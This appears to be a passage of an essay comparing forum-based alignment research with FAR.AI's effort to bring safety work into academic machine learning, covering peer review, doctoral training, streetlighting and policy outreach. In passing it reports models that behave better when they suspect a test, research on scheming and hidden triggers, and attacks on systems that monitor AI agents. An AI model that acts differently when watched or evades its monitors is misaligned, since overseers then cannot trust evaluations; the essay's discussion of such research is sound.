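| Career credit | Counts towards university jobs | Counts mainly within the safety field |
| Finished result | A measurement or method that others can check | An argument, a counterexample or a promising half-answer |

The difference in what counts as a finished result probably affects the research most. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says on its website that it is unsatisfied with an algorithm if it can see any plausible way the algorithm could eventually break down. ARC can therefore rule out most ideas on paper without building them, at the risk of missing methods that exploit some helpful structure in real models. A forum suits this approach well because one reader can quickly find a flaw in an idea and save others from working on it. A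 conference reviewer would probably ask for experiments. In the Go papers, FAR.AI also looked for a way to break something that seemed to work, but its counterexample was a program that beat KataGo and that anyone could run.

Readers also differ in what they need explained. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a blog post about papers its staff were taking to ICML, begins by explaining that ICML is over forty years old and among the most influential conferences in AI research. A machine learning professor already knows that, but may need a paragraph on why anyone would worry about a model hiding its goals.

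The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Redwood didn't write for the public, either. An older version of ARC's website directs readers to its blog for its research, and Christiano hoped that AI companies would adopt ARC's ideas after it described them publicly and talked to the companies' employees. Redwood also wanted AI companies to adopt its techniques. In a 2021 forum Q&A, its staff offered a simple model in which a company uses a safety technique if the pressure to use it is greater than the inconvenience. Redwood planned to reduce the inconvenience by trying techniques on a small scale first, so that companies could get help from people who had already made them work. It thought prominent publications were "probably useful" but had no plans to promote its techniques heavily in the press.

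MIRI has sometimes kept its results to itself. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 people in the field that FAR.AI published, Ajeya Cotra said MIRI did this because it feared that its insights would help companies build more capable AI and that publishing them would add to the hype. She thought the secrecy was a bad sign, because secret research gets little feedback and a group with impressive results would be more tempted to share them. This is a critic's account, and nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

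People who prefer forums often complain about peer review. *Publish or perish*, a forum post on making alignment work legible to academics, drew a reply from someone who had worked on alignment full time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper and had no immediate plans to start. Another commenter, who had recently left neuroscience, called waiting for review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". This commenter argued that experts discuss journal articles in private, while a blog's readers can all see the argument and join in.

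Forum comments depend on who happens to be interested. A conference reviewer is supposed to read the paper, while a forum reader can skip anything long, difficult or unfashionable. MacKinlay and Riedel raise this problem in *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), their plan for a peer-reviewed journal of alignment research. They think trends and hype can leave some forum work without proper review, and that forums lack the official standing of a journal.

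### How separate are the two routes?

FAR.AI also uses forums. The Fund for Alignment Research announced itself on two of them, where it could expect to find engineers who already wanted to work on safety. The announcement was also partly about reaching a wider audience, since it advertised for writers and designers to present results to "the AI research community and key stakeholders". Gleave's essay on vulnerable AI systems appeared on both LessWrong and FAR.AI's site. He also argued on the Alignment Forum that more of its readers should do doctorates.

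Forum-first organisations also write papers. NeurIPS accepted Redwood's paper on training a language model to avoid describing injuries. But Redwood at first published causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what a network is doing, only as Alignment Forum posts, although it considered this its most notable project at the time. The Alignment Research Center announced on its blog a paper that gives formal definitions and deals with hidden triggers in machine learning models. Dan Hendrycks recommended much the same subject, trojans, to academics in San Francisco.

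MIRI's change is more surprising. Its governance team had six papers at a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML in July 2026, the conference that FAR.AI's Seoul workshop accompanied. In one, Robi Rahman asks whether a developer could evade limits on training by spreading the work across many small sites. He finds that a developer could exceed the highest threshold in current regulation, 10^26 computing operations, with less than $4 billion of hardware in units too small for regulators to track.

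Another of MIRI's papers, by Naci Cankaya, won a best paper award. An inspector might check what a data centre is running by repeating a calculation and comparing the answers. Small rounding differences between machines usually prevent an exact match, and a cheat could hide information in those differences. Cankaya shows that most of them come from how the developer sets up the hardware and software, so an inspector who knows the setup can reproduce the answer exactly.

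A reviewer can judge either paper without sharing MIRI's view that governments may need to halt the most advanced AI research. MIRI has therefore adapted to academics in much the same way as FAR.AI, though workshop papers get lighter review.

### The case for academics

Machine learning researchers are a large audience. AI Impacts sent its latest survey to nearly 20,000 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues. Redwood Research's blog has a little over 9,000 subscribers, many of whom presumably care about AI safety already. That is a lot for a specialist blog, and more people than the Alignment Workshops have reached, with nearly 1,400 attendances across all eight. But if one in twenty of the researchers on the survey list took up a safety problem, the field would gain about a thousand people, many with students and equipment of their own.

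Redwood's staff liked this idea in 2021 and gave two reasons, in the *How do we know the AMA answers are coming from real Redwood* thread, for wanting to make better use of academia. Researchers with no interest in existential risk might still produce something valuable, and those already worried about it would have more freedom to work on it at a university. The person who raised the subject had suggested an approach much like FAR.AI's, writing alignment problems in a "publishing-friendly" form with metrics that ordinary university researchers could work on.

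Academics also have skills that alignment researchers sometimes lack. Gleave argues this in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, which Alejandro Ortega and Sean McGowan drafted from conversations with him. In the comments, he lists basic habits that a doctorate drills into people, such as comparing a method with a simple baseline, repeating an experiment from several random starting points in case the first result was luck, and reporting how uncertain the answer is. He often found these missing from safety research by people without a doctorate or a good mentor.

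Gleave's main argument is about learning to choose research problems. He wants more "research leads", people who can come up with a new agenda and judge which of its ideas deserve attention. Testing one idea may take six months, so someone working alone gets very little practice. A student with a good supervisor can propose an idea every week and immediately hear why it will or won't work. Gleave doesn't recommend a doctorate for most jobs in AI safety, and thinks an engineer will learn faster on a strong team. But research leads need training, and universities already provide it on a large scale.

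Gleave acknowledges that academic incentives are "mostly unrelated to real-world impact" and that a doctorate does little to teach students whether a successful project would matter for safety. He suggests filling the gap with safety workshops, time in a shared office with safety researchers, or an internship at a safety organisation. FAR.AI offers the first two, so he has an interest in this advice, though it is a reasonable response to the problem.

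One commenter objected that many doctoral programmes teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes encourage fraud, and that almost any other job would be better preparation than working under a bad supervisor. Gleave agreed that such labs exist and told applicants to ask a supervisor's current students hard questions. But he had seen plenty of people with flawed supervisors become good researchers, perhaps because they also learned from classmates and reviewers. He acknowledged that selection might explain some of this, since universities admit people who were likely to do well anyway.

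Governments may also listen to academics more readily than to alignment organisations or AI companies. According to Tan, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued at the Vienna workshop that much of the debate about governing AI still rested on precaution and speculation, and that progress would require clear concepts, solid evidence and agreement among experts. Forum posts can supply concepts, but a minister who wants to know what experts agree on will probably look for people with university positions and published papers. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Gleave also recommends more voices independent of corporate interests, such as academics. Three interviewees thought the safety community was too close to the leading AI companies, where many of its members work.

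### Looking under the streetlight

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on theory, thinks most of the field has settled on problems that are easy to make progress on. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

He imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. He gets some small but visible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying, though it is hard to measure whether he has reduced the danger from AI. If this happens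 across the field, it fills up with people like Bob.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, in which a researcher glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to start, turns to something easier, and only then finds a reason why it will help. He mainly blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which he thinks brings in people without enough technical knowledge to see how to start on the hard problems. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the abilities of a physics postdoc and letting them form a mostly separate community. FAR.AI is trying to do nearly the opposite by bringing alignment into the existing field of machine learning.

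Peer review seems likely to add to the pressure the essay describes, though the essay isn't mainly about universities, because a reviewer can check Bob's results but has nothing to check from Alice. FAR.AI shows some signs of this pressure. Gleave was most enthusiastic about designs that survive the failure of some of their parts, yet FAR.AI's best-known papers are about robustness, a more crowded subject. Agent foundations has hardly appeared at the workshops.

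Wentworth's readers were divided. One, reviewing the essay for LessWrong more than a year later, thought that much of what he called streetlighting was a sensible preference for problems people can solve, and that he hadn't explained well enough why it wasn't sensible. Another found the essay insightful but thought people could do great alignment work by following well-developed curiosity, without working directly on the whole problem. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

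Nine of the 17 interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field had relied too much on abstract theoretical arguments. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's older theory, saying there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. He thought the best work was all empirical now that such models exist. Gleave mostly agreed with the critics but warned against going too far in the other direction.

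The case for FAR.AI's choice depends mainly on whether today's models contain small versions of the problems that would make a much more capable system dangerous. Redwood's staff said in 2021 that if most of the alignment problem shows up in miniature, people who never think about existential risk will do much more of the necessary work. In San Diego, Marius Hobbhahn described models that behave better when they suspect a test, which suggests that at least one important problem does show up this way. But if the worst problems appear only in systems that people can no longer oversee, academics could publish excellent papers for years and still miss them.

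At the London workshop in March 2026, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind offered theorists a compromise. He thought many theoretical proposals had little to do with how developers train and release modern systems, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*. He advised theorists to choose topics that practitioners care about, make testable predictions, and offer concrete solutions, taking into account how much computing those solutions need and how hard they are to build.

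This is good advice for getting a machine learning engineer to use an idea. I would be more careful with its advice on topics, because practitioners may not yet care about a problem they haven't run into. Few would have chosen deceptive alignment in 2019, when they had no models to test for it. Testable predictions seem a better requirement, since a theorist can work on an unpopular subject and still explain what would prove the theory wrong.

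MacKinlay and Riedel's journal is meant for papers that deserve a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but don't suit a machine learning conference, for instance because they don't improve a score on a standard benchmark. It would start with theory, including the theory of agents, and pay its reviewers. Accepted papers would come with a reviewer's note on who should read them and what to be careful about. The journal may not suit very speculative philosophy, though. When someone asked about such work, the organisers worried that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new journal in a technical field.

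### Thousands of papers, little progress

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking other people's defences, gave a talk at FAR.AI's Vienna workshop that was awkward for the organisation. Tan reports that he looked back on a decade of research into adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a model. Academics had published thousands of papers with little to show for them. He urged alignment researchers to "learn from our mistakes" by choosing their problems carefully and developing good ways to test solutions, or risk spending years on ideas that don't work.

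The history of adversarial robustness research raises a serious objection to FAR.AI's strategy. The field already had the clear problems, benchmarks and many talented academics that FAR.AI hopes to bring to alignment. Yet peer reviewers accepted many defences that later failed, so a rising number of safety papers may not mean that anyone is safer.

FAR.AI's own work does better on testing, at least. Tseng and colleagues retrained their attacker against every defence of the Go programs. A less careful team could have tested the defences against only the old attacks and announced a success. Carlini's warning is mostly about poorly chosen problems and weak tests, which researchers can avoid while still working in academia.

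Redwood's experience suggests that staying away from the academic literature doesn't help. In its injury project, Redwood paid people to find prompts that led a story-continuing language model to describe someone getting hurt, then used those examples to train the model not to. The staff didn't expect the process to work directly on far more capable systems, but thought it would be useful practice for methods that might. The results were disappointing. A forum commenter, Dan H, called the failure "wholly unsurprising" after almost a decade of similar attempts by hundreds or even thousands of machine learning researchers. On one standard test of image classifiers, the best defence at the time still got fewer than half the images right after changes people could barely see. He thought attacks on text were a closer comparison, and pointed out that researchers at Meta had worked on those before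 Redwood.

Academic publishing and writing for forums first both let people repeat old mistakes. A Redwood researcher with more contact with the robustness field might have expected the problem sooner, but NeurIPS still accepted the paper, which somewhat supports Carlini's view.

### Can reviewers keep up?

New models come out much faster than conference reviewers can assess papers about them. Redwood Research published at least five blog posts between 5 and 23 October 2026. One, also published on the blog of the testing organisation METR, was about attacks on the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and OpenAI can use a result like that straight away.

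FAR.AI avoids most of this by posting preprints and by publishing its tests of commercial models itself. MacKinlay and Riedel hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. Some findings also last much longer than a product. Eighteen months after the first Go preprint, a retrained adversary could still beat the latest KataGo more often than not.

The delay is harder to avoid when training people. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years, and concedes that this looks unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world within that time. One commenter pointed out that people who expect the transformation "within ten years" can't count on five years of study followed by five of useful work, because it could come next year. Another replied that a doctorate could still be worth it if it made someone's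 later research, say, three times as good, since half the time at three times the value would give 1.5 times the total.

That calculation depends on there being time for research after the doctorate. If there isn't, only the research done during the doctorate counts, so students have a good reason to choose a supervisor who will let them work on safety from the start. This also suggests that workshops for professors have an advantage over recruiting new students, because a professor can begin a project the same term.

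### Talking to each other

Eight of the 17 people in *Big Picture AI Safety* called the alignment field too insular, and two of those eight wanted more contact with academia. They accepted that posting on forums saves people from adjusting their work to academic tastes, but said that it means less peer review and lower average quality, and that the field misses out on talented people elsewhere in machine learning. Others complained that safety researchers dismissed colleagues who study present harms, ignored social science or put newcomers off with jargon. Holly Elmore suspected that some of this was deliberate, because people enjoyed working only with like-minded people.

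Agreement from two of the 17 interviewees is weak support for FAR.AI's strategy. The interviewer didn't cover every subject with everyone, so others may have agreed without mentioning it. But all 17 already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and Gleave was interviewed and also commented on drafts.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who are outside the AI safety community, made a stronger criticism in a 2024 paper in the peer-reviewed journal *First Monday*. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that the ways it recruits people and produces knowledge reinforce each other. On this view, field-building can add people who hold a set of beliefs and so make those beliefs look better supported.

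FAR.AI is open to this charge, since it has run a prize competition, gets most of its money from a funder within the same community and decides who attends its workshops. Its best defence is that it also submits work to anonymous reviewers who don't have to share its beliefs, and invites at least some people who question the field's methods. In London, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford and UK AISI compared research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with 1970s experiments on whether apes could learn language. He warned that researchers could mislead themselves through circular methods. Summerfield is not a complete outsider, since he works for a government AI safety body, but the field needs this sort of criticism from people trained in other subjects.

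Writing for outsiders also takes practice. A commenter on MacKinlay and Riedel's announcement complained that it seemed to address LessWrong rather than the wider research community, citing phrases such as "key bets" and "counterfactually positive impact". The organisers replied that they just tended to talk that way, and promised to use more conventional language.

### Are academics still the audience?

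FAR.AI now wants to close what it calls the gap between research and adoption. Its 2026 operating model is a pipeline from in-house research through workshops and grants to prototypes and adoption. To encourage adoption, FAR.AI tests models before release, advises developers, trains government staff and brings decision-makers together. It also publishes safety rankings of models to give companies a reason to invest in safety.

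Redwood's comparison of pressure and inconvenience explains this model rather well. A working prototype makes a safety method less inconvenient for a company to use, while a public ranking or a new regulation adds pressure. Redwood focused on reducing inconvenience in 2021, and FAR.AI now works on both.

Academics come in only at the field-building stage, so they have nominally become a means of reaching developers and governments. Gleave's opening talk in London is consistent with this. He argued that the main obstacle to coordination on AI safety was the lack of a shared standard, and that the field already had useful tools but was largely failing to use them. If he is right, one company or regulator adopting an existing method may help more than another hundred academic papers.

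FAR.AI's events have changed to include more policy. It scheduled a conference, Technical Innovations for AI Policy, in Washington for 30 and 31 March 2026, four weeks after the London workshop. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, the London programme included two EU officials speaking about the code of practice for companies that build the most advanced models. Gillian Hadfield proposed that independent organisations verify whether AI systems meet safety standards, supported by existing tools such as liability law, insurance and government purchasing rules.

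But the new audiences need academics for some things. Stephen Casper of MIT showed in London how machine learning researchers can influence policy by making vague terms in legislation measurable. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a policy think tank, pointed researchers to the EU's scientific panel and advisory forum, where they can advise regulators. Zhijing Jin of the Max Planck Institute argued that academic settings allow independent work on risks the field has neglected, such as harm to democratic values. An AI company could do some of this itself, but a regulator would have good reason to want an independent view as well.

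The workshops may therefore be useful to FAR.AI even if they persuade very few academics to work on alignment. A professor who doesn't change her research after attending could still meet an official there who needs it.
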